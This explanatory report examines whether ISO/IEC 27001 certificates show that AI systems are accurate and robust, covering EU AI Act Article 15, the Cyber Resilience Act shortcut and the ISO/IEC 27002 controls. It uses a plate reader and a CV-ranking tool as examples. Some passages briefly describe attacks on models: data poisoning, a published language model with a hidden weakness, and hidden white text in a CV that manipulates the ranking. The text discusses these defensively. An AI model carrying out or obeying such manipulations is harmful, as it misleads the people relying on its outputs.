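# Do information security management standards cover the accuracy and robustness of AI systems?

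## What a security certificate attests, and what accuracy and robustness are

An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, risk assessments, controls and reviews that an organisation uses to protect its information. The best-known ISMS standard is ISO/IEC 27001, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition came out in October 2022, and GlobalSpec's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022), a catalogue entry, also lists an amendment from February 2024. An organisation that follows the standard can pay an outside body to audit it, and receives a certificate if it passes. ISO reported over 50,000 certificates in more than 140 countries for 2021. A brochure from the certification company SGS (2025) gives a figure above 96,700 but no source for it.

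Many organisations that hold the certificate now build or buy AI systems. Does the certificate show that those systems give correct outputs, and keep doing so when an input is disturbed or someone tries to fool them? Where it does not, which separate tests are needed to show it?

### The three properties of information

ISO/IEC (2024), which sets rules for the bodies that certify ISMSs, defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO explains each with an example of a failure, and the examples include accidents as well as crime. Confidentiality means that only the right people can access the information, and it fails when criminals obtain clients' login details and sell them. Integrity means that data is stored reliably, with nothing erased or damaged, and it fails when a staff member accidentally deletes a row from a file. Availability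 means that the organisation and its clients can access the information when they need it, and it fails when the database goes offline and there is no proper backup.

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, so confidentiality, integrity and availability apply to it as they do to a payroll spreadsheet. A thief can copy it, a careless engineer can overwrite it, and a broken server can make it unavailable.

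ISO/IEC adds in a note that other properties, including reliability, "can also be involved" in information security. This leaves a little room for a wider reading, but the risk assessment that every certified organisation must carry out is about confidentiality, integrity and availability.

### How an organisation gets the certificate

The steps below follow ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the final draft of the current edition.

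The organisation first sets the scope of its ISMS, which is the set of activities, sites and systems the ISMS covers. It has to write this down and consider where its work depends on other organisations.

The organisation then carries out a risk assessment. It decides what level of risk it will accept and looks for ways in which information inside the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It assigns each risk an owner, estimates how likely the risk is and how bad the consequences would be, compares the result with the acceptance level, and ranks the risks for treatment.

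Then the organisation chooses its controls. A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it where it is, such as access restriction, logging or security testing. The organisation may design its own controls or take them from any source, but it must compare its choice with the reference list in Annex A of the standard to check that it has not missed anything necessary. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, justifies them, records whether each one is in place, and gives reasons for leaving out any control in Annex A. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Once the system is running, the organisation audits itself at intervals, management reviews the results, and people fix the problems found.

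An organisation must meet every requirement in the main clauses, but it defines the scope, sets the acceptable level of risk and chooses the controls. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate with quite different measures in place. ISO/IEC also notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always change the risk as intended or assumed, so having one in place doesn't guarantee its effect.

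ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for the outside audit. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, carry out these audits and issue the certificates, and an accreditation body may confirm that a certification body is competent. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by one such accreditation body, the first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, check that the organisation is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they go on site to see whether the system operates and has an effect. They interview people, watch processes and read records. They work from samples, and their report must carry a disclaimer saying so. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision, and they need to see that the organisation has dealt with every major failing and has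 a plan for the minor ones.

Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, with a full recertification audit in the third year. The auditors consider whether the management system enables the organisation to meet its legal obligations, but IAS, citing the rulebook, cautions that this is not a legal compliance audit.

### What the certificate covers

For example, TÜV SÜD (2025), a German certification body, issued a certificate to DIN, the German standards institute. It attests that DIN "has established and applies an Information Security Management System" according to its Statement of Applicability, and that an audit has proved that DIN fulfils the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001:2022. The certificate covers the development, operation and support of digital platforms for managing national and international standards, except at DIN Media, one of the three sites, where it covers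 only support. It is valid from 22 August 2025 to 21 August 2028. It identifies the Statement of Applicability by version and date but doesn't reproduce it, so a customer who wants to know which controls DIN chose has to ask for that document.

If DIN used an AI model on those platforms to find the right standard for a user's query, protecting the model would plausibly fall within the certificate's scope. But the certificate would not show how often the model finds the right standard.

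Management-system certification works this way in general. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards?* (2021) explains that the certifier certifies the management system, not the organisation itself or its products and services. This holds even for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, where one would most expect a certificate to cover products. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the international association of accreditation bodies (IAF), stresses that the requirements are for the organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". In its answer to *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), European Accreditation said that a producer may not put the certification mark on the can or bottle, and that any written statement there must refer to the management system.

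*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, applies the same point to AI. It notes that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 is "at organisation level, not at system level", whereas choosing the right security measures for an AI system requires an analysis of that system. The certification company BSI goes a bit further in *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?*, telling certificate holders that their scope does not automatically extend to AI. BSI has a reason to stress this gap, since it sells certification to a separate AI management standard, but its claim follows from the scope rule. A certificate covers an organisation's AI systems only if the organisation has put them inside the scope.

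A security certificate may be at least weak evidence that an AI service is well run. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, summarises a further joint statement on what customers can expect from any certified management system, including that the organisation specifies the characteristics of its products and services and monitors them. A company that keeps records, assigns responsibility and follows up its mistakes is probably a safer choice than one that doesn't. But the same list ties the organisation's policy to the purpose of the specific standard, which here is information security. A model's error rate would be relevant only if the organisation had decided to treat errors as a security matter.

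### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs are correct, or how close they are to correct, on a stated task and population, by a stated metric. A spam filter that sorts 980 out of 1,000 emails correctly at an insurance office has an accuracy of 98% on that office's mail. If the filter is moved to a hospital, its accuracy there is unknown until someone measures it again, so an accuracy figure means little without its task and population. Bezombes and colleagues point out that machine learning cannot, by design, reach 100%, and that the range of possible inputs makes exhaustive testing difficult.

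An input perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to an input that does not change the correct output. For example, typing "tomorow" instead of "tomorrow" into a translation app is a perturbation because the correct translation stays the same. A typo that turns "not" into "now" is not a perturbation, because it changes the sentence's meaning and the app should translate it differently.

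Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. A dictation app that is almost as accurate on a train as in a quiet room is robust to background noise. Robustness is of little use without accuracy, however. A spam filter that delivers every message is robust to misspellings, but if half the mail is spam, its accuracy is only 50%.

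Natural robustness is robustness to changes nobody intended, such as noise, weather, typing errors or a shift in the population. For example, a plant-identification app shows natural robustness when it still recognises a daisy in a photo taken in drizzle.

Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that an attacker has chosen to make the system fail. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a spam filter. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Bezombes and colleagues compare it to an optical illusion for the algorithm.

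Natural and adversarial robustness differ mostly in that natural errors occur by chance, while an attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail. A decent spam filter can handle most ordinary typing errors. But a spammer can try fifty spellings, keep the one that gets through, and send it a million times. A filter with an excellent record on typing errors may still let that one spelling through. This matters more for machine learning than for most software because, as Bezombes and colleagues note, small changes to a model's input can lead to large changes in its output.

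### A secure model that gets it wrong

A hypothetical motorway operator bills drivers by photographing their number plates. It holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose scope includes the plate-reading model. The model file is stored on a well-guarded server that only two administrators can access. Every night a script computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and confirms that it matches the fingerprint of the approved version.

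Vibration from passing lorries shakes a camera slightly out of focus. Anyone looking at the picture can still see that the plate ends in an 8, but the model reads it as a B, and a driver who was nowhere near the motorway gets the bill.

The output is wrong because the model's natural robustness failed, even though every security control worked. Nobody unauthorised saw the model file, so it remained confidential. The file's fingerprint matches, so its integrity is intact, and the server answered at once, so the model was available.

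Security can also fail without affecting accuracy. If a thief copies the model file, the file is no longer confidential, but the model still reads plates as well as before.

The billing database has kept exactly the value the model sent, so its integrity is intact in the narrow sense, even though the entry is false. The operator could also define integrity more broadly, list misread plates as a threat to its billing data, and add a control such as a human check of doubtful readings. That would be sensible, but it would be the operator's own choice, and the certificate would not show it. The operator would still have to measure the errors to find out whether the check catches enough of them.

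Deliberate attacks are harder to classify. Suppose a driver puts a small sticker on the plate that makes the model misread it, though people still read it correctly. Bezombes and colleagues classify this as an integrity attack, even though nobody has touched the model or the stored data. So at least some specialists use security terms to cover part of adversarial robustness. The blurred picture doesn't fit those terms as well, because their narrow definition of AI cybersecurity is protection against attacks, and they put accuracy and robustness in general among the wider features that complement it. The newest security guidance for AI, ISO/IEC 27090, has a similar focus. It appeared in October 2026, and a commentary, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, finds that it mainly covers deliberate attacks and largely leaves out natural and accidental causes.

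### Four kinds of standard

Much of the confusion about certificates comes from the word "standard", which covers documents that do very different jobs.

A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages part of its work. To meet ISO/IEC 27001, the motorway operator must have a process for finding and treating security risks and assign responsibility for it.

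A control catalogue is a list of measures to choose from, with advice on how to apply them. The main one for information security is ISO/IEC 27002, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27000:2026* describes as guidance that supports ISO/IEC 27001, the standard against which organisations can be certified. The contents page of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new overview of the whole family of standards, lists the catalogue under "candidate necessary information security controls". The measures are candidates because an organisation has to apply one only if its own risk treatment shows that it needs it.

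A product standard sets requirements that the product itself has to meet. One for plate readers might require the device to read at least 99% of plates correctly in daylight and 97% in rain. But a product standard may not cover accuracy. Bezombes and colleagues mention the ISO/IEC 15408 series, which evaluators use for IT products with security functions. A good result under it would concern those functions, not how well the device reads plates.

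A test method specifies which pictures to take, how many, how to disturb them and how to count the errors. ISO/IEC TS 4213, on assessing the performance of machine-learning classifiers, is an example. A method alone produces only a number, such as 96.2% in rain. Deciding whether that number is a pass or a fail requires an acceptance criterion, a threshold fixed before the test, which may come from a product standard, a contract or a law. This plate reader fails the 97% threshold for rain above, but the operator's security certificate is still valid.

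## What the law requires on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack. The text of the Act gives little support for treating an organisation's security certificate as even partial proof of accuracy and robustness.

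### Which systems Article 15 covers

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices that use AI are high-risk for this second reason.

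The motorway operator's plate reader is probably not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits the term "safety component" to parts that prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or that endanger people or property when they fail. If the plate reader makes a mistake, a driver receives the wrong bill, but nobody is hurt. Article 15 would therefore not apply, and any accuracy threshold would have to come from a contract or another law.

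A hypothetical company sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, which is one of the purposes in Annex III.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on its help site for the Act, gives the full text in five paragraphs. The Commission's 2021 proposal had four, without the one on benchmarks. Papers based on the proposal therefore cite the robustness rule as Article 15(3) and the cybersecurity rule as Article 15(4). In the final law, these rules are Article 15(4) and 15(5).

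**Paragraph 1** requires the provider to design the system so that it reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. It doesn't give a number for that level. Article 8 requires the provider to consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. The law therefore requires acceptance criteria, in the form of these thresholds, but lets the provider choose them.

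The reference to the lifecycle means a good test result at launch is not enough. Suppose the hiring company trained its tool on CVs that people wrote themselves, and a few years later most applicants let a chatbot write theirs. The tool may then rank people much less accurately, even though nobody has changed its code.

**Paragraph 2** places a duty on the Commission, not on providers. The Commission must work with bodies such as measurement institutes to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance, but it only has to do so "as appropriate". The paragraph sets no minimum level of performance for the hiring company to meet.

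**Paragraph 3** requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind the figure. A buyer needs both because an accuracy figure alone can mislead. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejects everybody is 95% accurate but finds none of the suitable applicants. Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions to give the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity too, along with any known circumstances that could affect them.

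**Paragraph 4** requires high-risk systems to be robust. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. For the hiring tool, this could be an applicant who uploads a sideways scan, or a recruitment website that suddenly changes its file format. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures.

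Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" has no upper limit, which fits poorly with the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. The phrase is probably best read as requiring the provider to do what is feasible and proportionate for the system's purpose, but the paragraph containing it doesn't say so.

The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. Anyone who runs an ISMS will know these, but they mostly help when something stops working. If the hiring tool scrambles two-column CVs, a second copy of the same model will scramble them too. A different model might not, and a person reviewing the doubtful cases would probably notice the problem.

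Paragraph 4 also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose the hiring tool starts with a slight bias against graduates of one college. Employers then hire fewer of them, the tool learns from fewer examples of them doing well, and it ranks the next group even lower. No attacker is involved, and every stored record may be accurate, so a data integrity check would find nothing wrong.

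**Paragraph 5** covers cybersecurity. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI.

| Type of attack in Article 15(5) | What the attacker does | Example with the hiring tool |
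|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | A training school plants fake records of successful hires, so that the model learns to favour its graduates |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates a ready-made component that the provider uses in training | Someone publishes a free language model with a hidden weakness, and the provider builds on it |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Designs an input that makes the model go wrong | An applicant adds white text on a white background that pushes the CV up the ranking |
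| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information that should stay secret | A rival sends the tool thousands of questions to find out whose CVs the provider trained it on |

The paragraph ends this list with "model flaws", which is a little odd because a flaw is a weakness, not an attack.

The meaning of "unauthorised third parties" could also be disputed. A job applicant who is allowed to upload a CV might hide text in it to manipulate the ranking. The better reading is that this applicant is unauthorised, because nobody authorised the manipulation. Adversarial examples usually arrive through the same channel as ordinary inputs, so if everyone allowed to use that channel counted as authorised, the mention of adversarial examples would cover very little.

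### Are adversarial examples a matter of robustness or cybersecurity?

Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but the Act puts it under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to reconcile the two vocabularies. It finds that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance, but differ in the cause of disruption they address. Paragraph 4 covers unintentional disruptions, which corresponds to natural robustness, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones and so includes adversarial robustness. Paragraph 5 also covers attacks that may not affect the model's performance, such as the theft of confidential training data.

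This reading fits the text well, because paragraph 5 names adversarial examples. It is also consistent with Bezombes and colleagues, who classified such attacks as attacks on integrity.

In practice, the same input can fall under either paragraph 4 or paragraph 5. Suppose the designer of a CV template left some invisible keywords in the page margin. An applicant who uses the template without noticing them has caused an accidental disturbance, which paragraph 4 covers. If another applicant adds the same keywords on purpose, that is an attack under paragraph 5. The files are identical and the tool will make the same mistake, so the provider can't tell from the input which paragraph applies and needs to test for both accidental disturbances and attacks.

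The split can also cause problems inside a company. If the security team is responsible for everything the law calls cybersecurity, it is responsible for adversarial examples too. A team that is good at managing passwords, patches and backups may never have tested a model against them. The machine-learning team may have the skills to do so, but could assume that cybersecurity is another team's responsibility.

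Nolte and colleagues also criticise the Act for leaving key terms undefined. Article 3 contains dozens of definitions, but none for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It does define a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, but this helps only a little. For example, "consistently" in paragraph 1 could mean that the hiring tool must be as accurate in December as in January, or that it must work equally well on a nurse's CV and a welder's. A provider would need a different test for each meaning, and a tool could easily pass one and fail the other.

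Nolte and colleagues hope that their analysis will help the people who write standards, Commission guidelines and benchmarks fill these gaps. For now, providers have to choose their own definitions and defend them. A few of the paper's quotations from the Act differ from the final wording, so it is safer to quote the Act directly.

### The duty applies to the whole system

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, examines what providers would have to do to meet the cybersecurity requirement. It analyses the proposal, not the final law, and isn't binding. But the final Article 15 still applies to AI systems, so the report's main argument applies to the final law too.

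The argument is that a model is only one component of an AI system, while the legal duty applies to the whole system. The hiring tool, for example, also includes the upload page, the software that turns a PDF into plain text, the database and the screen the recruiter sees. The provider should carry out a security risk assessment based on how these parts fit together, then combine proven cybersecurity practices with controls made for AI.

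The Joint Research Centre accepts that methods for securing models have limits. Under the system-wide view, a provider may still comply if it reduces the risk with measures elsewhere in the system. For example, if the hiring company cannot train a model to ignore hidden text, it could convert every CV into an image so that the model reads only what a person could see. This would block hidden text without making the model itself any harder to manipulate.

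An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is reasonable evidence that a company follows proven security practices, provided that the AI system is within the certificate's scope. It does not show that the company has the AI-specific controls, or that the practices and controls together are enough for that system.

The report also concludes that meeting the cybersecurity requirement may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. If so, a provider could not lawfully sell such a system in the EU, however good its security management was. The report dates from September 2023, and both attacks and defences have changed since then, so it is better to treat this as a possibility to rule out for each system than as a conclusion about any current technology.

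### Two legal shortcuts for cybersecurity

The Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, contain two provisions that each allow a provider to use proof of cybersecurity obtained elsewhere to meet part of Article 15.

#### Certification under a European scheme

According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it holds a certificate from a scheme under Regulation (EU) 2019/881. This rule is in Article 42(2). The regulation, known as the EU Cybersecurity Act, allows the EU to set up its own certification schemes. Authorities start from the assumption that a certified system complies, but only as far as the certificate covers the requirements. If the certificate covers access control but not data poisoning, the provider still has to deal with data poisoning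 separately.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard, not a certification scheme under that regulation, so its certificate gives no presumption of conformity under Article 42(2).

Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate from the right kind of scheme is presumed to meet only the cybersecurity requirements, not those on accuracy and robustness. According to Recital 122, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the presumption applies "without prejudice to the requirements related to robustness and accuracy" (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

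#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include hardware and software. Its Article 12 treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities both satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements. The manufacturer must also show that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. It does this in the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for meeting the law.

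The condition about the declaration makes the shortcut much less attractive, because a manufacturer that proves ordinary software security must still show that the system meets the level required by Article 15, only in a different document. Under the relevant recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, includes this recital.

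Article 12 opens with the same kind of limit as recital 122, leaving the accuracy and robustness requirements untouched. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a reference to this shortcut to the AI Act, as Article 42(3), to make the link between the two laws easier to see. The new paragraph depends on the same conditions and mentions only cybersecurity. A recital adds that the link itself should not change.

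Some high-risk systems cannot use this shortcut because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover them. Medical devices, for instance, have their own EU rules. The Act may also not cover software offered purely as an online service, which could well exclude the hiring tool.

#### What the shortcuts reach

Neither shortcut covers accuracy or natural robustness. A certificate or declaration can cover adversarial robustness if Nolte and colleagues are right to place adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and if somebody has assessed the system's resistance to them. A buyer who sees a claim based on either shortcut should therefore ask which adversarial examples, if any, the assessment included.

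An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not qualify for either shortcut and has no formal legal effect on any of the requirements in Article 15. It may still be useful as supporting evidence, since a company with good vulnerability handling will find the Cyber Resilience Act's process requirements easier to meet.

### Who checks that a system complies

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, Article 43 lets providers do this themselves, without review by an outside body. The provider of a hiring tool examines its own system and documents, signs a declaration of conformity and can then start selling.

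Unlike providers of other Annex III systems, providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers that have not fully applied such standards or specifications need a notified body, an independent assessor that an EU country has approved for this work.

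AI in products under Annex I follows the assessment procedure of the product's own law. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that an AI safety component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Where a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they may still do so, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.

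As of December 2026, the EU has cited a quality management standard for the AI Act, but the cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 and the standards on accuracy and robustness are still drafts. Manufacturers therefore have no cited standard to apply for cybersecurity, accuracy or robustness.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets stricter assessment procedures for products that it classes as important or critical, for example because they secure authentication and access to other systems. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system that the AI Act would let the provider assess alone, the stricter procedures apply to its cybersecurity. The provider still assesses everything else, so an outside assessor may examine the product's security while only the provider checks its accuracy.

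A provider that uses self-assessment still has to test its system. Its technical documentation has to demonstrate that the system complies, and Annex IV of the Act requires it to include the metrics for accuracy and robustness, dated and signed test reports, and, as a separate item, the cybersecurity measures. Records from an ISMS could supply much of the cybersecurity item, but not the test reports. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, and a provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

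### When the requirements apply

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. The main reason the European Parliament and Council gave for the delay was that standards and national authorities were not ready.

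| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide where product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act can give way |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 starts to apply to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's shortcut starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 starts to apply to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
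| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including those already on the market |

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA*, another law firm's copy of the article, gives the date for the Cyber Resilience Act. That date is nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems, so a hiring company could not rely on the shortcut for the first nine days.

The Omnibus amends the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 10 and 11 but leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged. However, it lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for some products under Annex I, if the product's own law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

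The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must add the AI requirements, including those of Article 15, to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial robot maker's accuracy and robustness duties will therefore come from that regulation, though they should be much the same.

Systems already on the market get a generous exemption. If the hiring company sells its tool before 2 December 2027 and makes no significant changes to the design afterwards, Article 15 never applies to it, unless the tool is meant for public authorities. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Whether software updated every few weeks stays exempt will depend heavily on how much retraining counts as a significant change. In 2029, buyers may therefore find two similar tools, only one of which has had to meet the accuracy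 and robustness requirements.

### How the rules for general-purpose models differ

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers the most capable of these models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

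Providers of these models must evaluate them and document adversarial testing. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. But Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, and these providers don't have to declare an accuracy figure.

"Adversarial testing" also has a different purpose in Article 55, where testers look for systemic risks, for example by trying to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon. A model could resist every such attempt and still rank a CV first because of text hidden in it.

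If the hiring company builds its tool on one of these models, it can't use the model provider's tests in place of its own, because Article 15 applies to the finished tool and the hiring company is that tool's provider. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the hiring company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the hiring company needs to comply. The hiring company would do well to ask for enough access to run its own accuracy and robustness tests, and for notice whenever the supplier changes the model, because a new version could invalidate the old results.

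## What the ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 controls do for a model

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 security controls, most of them in a single sentence. ISO/IEC 27002 lists the same controls under the same numbers and adds a purpose and detailed guidance for each. This guidance is only advice, so an organisation can depart from it and still pass an ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

The control numbers here are from the 2022 editions, which are still current. Older mapping tables may use different numbers. For example, change management is now 8.32 but used to be A.12.1.2.

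ISO/IEC also tags every control with the properties it protects. The only tags are confidentiality, integrity and availability, with none for accuracy or robustness. Every control in the table below carries all three tags.

### What each control adds and what it leaves untested

| Control | What it asks for | What a model gains | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 Threat intelligence | Collect and analyse information about security threats | Early news of attacks on similar models | Whether those attacks work on this model |
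| 5.19 to 5.23 Suppliers and cloud services | Manage the security risks of bought products and services | A genuine model file and, if the contract says so, notice of new versions | The model's accuracy on the buyer's own data |
| 8.8 Technical vulnerabilities | Find out about flaws, judge the exposure and act on it | Up-to-date software around the model | Mistakes the model makes without any software flaw |
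| 8.9 Configuration management | Define, record, monitor and review settings | The approved model version and settings stay in place | Whether the approved settings give good results |
| 8.16 Monitoring activities | Watch networks, systems and applications for anomalies | Alerts about probing, overload or odd patterns of use | Wrong outputs that look normal |
| 8.26 Application security requirements | Identify, specify and approve security requirements | A place to write down how much disturbance the model must withstand | Robustness, until someone writes that requirement and tests it |
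| 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance | Define and carry out security testing | A test process that could include the model | Accuracy and robustness, unless the organisation adds them |
| 8.32 Change management | Put changes through a fixed procedure | Approval, testing and records for each new version | Any loss of accuracy that happens without a change to the system |

The motorway operator can serve as the example again. Suppose it bought its plate-reading model from a supplier.

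### Threats and suppliers

Threat intelligence, as ISO/IEC describes it, includes general news about types of attackers, information about their methods and tools, and details of specific attacks. The guidance recommends using the results in security tests. For example, the operator might learn that drivers abroad are putting reflective film on their plates to confuse cameras. Its testers would then know what to try, but they would still have to test whether the film makes this model misread a plate. Threat intelligence is unlikely to help with pictures blurred by a passing lorry, because it concentrates on attackers.

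The supplier controls are useful for AI. The guidance suggests using cryptographic hashes or digital signatures to confirm that a component is genuine and unaltered. It also suggests contract terms that give the buyer advance notice of changes and the option to refuse them. These terms would also cover a new version of the model.

Control 5.22 also recommends checking that a supplier's service reaches the performance levels in the contract. If the contract promises 97% accuracy in rain, the operator has a good reason to measure it. But none of the supplier controls recommends that the operator negotiate an accuracy figure.

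The guidance on reliability is weaker. Under control 5.21, ISO/IEC calls the reliability of hardware and software "a matter of quality control" and suggests judging it by the vendor's reputation, since buyers generally can't inspect that quality control. Reputation may be enough for a router, but a license plate reader with an excellent reputation in the Netherlands may do badly on Polish plates. The operator can check this by running a few thousand of its own photos through the reader.

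### Settings, changes and monitoring

Suppose the plate reader gives each reading a confidence score and sends those below 0.90 to a human checker. An employee lowers the limit to 0.60 to get through the queue faster. Configuration management under control 8.9 should catch this, because it compares the actual settings with the approved ones. It would not show whether 0.90 was a sensible limit. To judge that, the operator needs to know how many readings above 0.90 are wrong.

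Change management under 8.32 covers replacing the whole model. The guidance recommends assessing the impact of a change, authorising it, testing it, planning a rollback and keeping records. An operator that includes an accuracy test in this procedure has a good defence against bad updates.

However, the procedure starts only when somebody changes the system. If the government introduces a new typeface for number plates, the model's accuracy may drop sharply even though the software, settings and servers stay the same. Nobody will have filed a change request, so the test will not run.

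Monitoring under control 8.16 could partly fill this gap. ISO/IEC recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour and looking for departures from it. The suggested baseline includes system use at normal and peak times, and when, where and how often people log in. The examples of anomalies include crashed processes, malware traffic and overloaded networks. They also include unusual system behaviour, a broad category under which the operator could reasonably track the share of low-confidence readings.

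Bezombes and colleagues similarly suggest in their 2023 report for ENISA that if users know a model's normal error measures, an unusual value may be a sign of a cybersecurity incident. They add that this works better against attacks on a massive scale than against specific ones. A specific attack, such as one driver using a sticker, won't noticeably change the average error.

A baseline also can't reveal errors that were there from the start. If the model has misread 2% of plates since the operator installed it, that rate is part of the baseline and triggers no alarm. To find the error rate, somebody has to compare a sample of photos with the readings.

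### Security requirements and security tests

The wording closest to robustness is in ISO/IEC's guidance on control 8.26, which lists "resilience against malicious attacks or unintentional disruptions" among possible application security requirements. Out of context, that would read as a definition of robustness covering both the adversarial and the natural kind.

The examples that follow, protection against buffer overflows and SQL injection, suggest something narrower. In a buffer overflow, an input is too long for the memory reserved for it and overwrites adjacent data. In an SQL injection, an input contains a database command that a badly written program carries out. A driver could attempt an SQL injection by printing a command under the number plate, hoping the plate reader passes it to the billing database.

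Input validation, another item under 8.26, should stop that trick, because a database command doesn't have the format of a number plate. But it won't stop the blurred 8 that the model reads as a B, because the photo is a valid image file of the right size and the reading is a valid number plate that belongs to someone else.

The guidance on secure coding, 8.28, is more helpful. It suggests checking that the output of a complex algorithm lies within safe bounds before a critical application uses it. The code for such a check is simple and therefore much easier to prove correct. The operator could look up each plate in the vehicle register and compare the registered make and colour with the car in the photo. If the register shows a red Fiat and the photo shows a white van, a person reviews the photo. This would prevent many wrong bills without improving the model. The operator would still have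 to count the wrong bills that the check misses, for instance when a white van's plate is misread as that of another white van.

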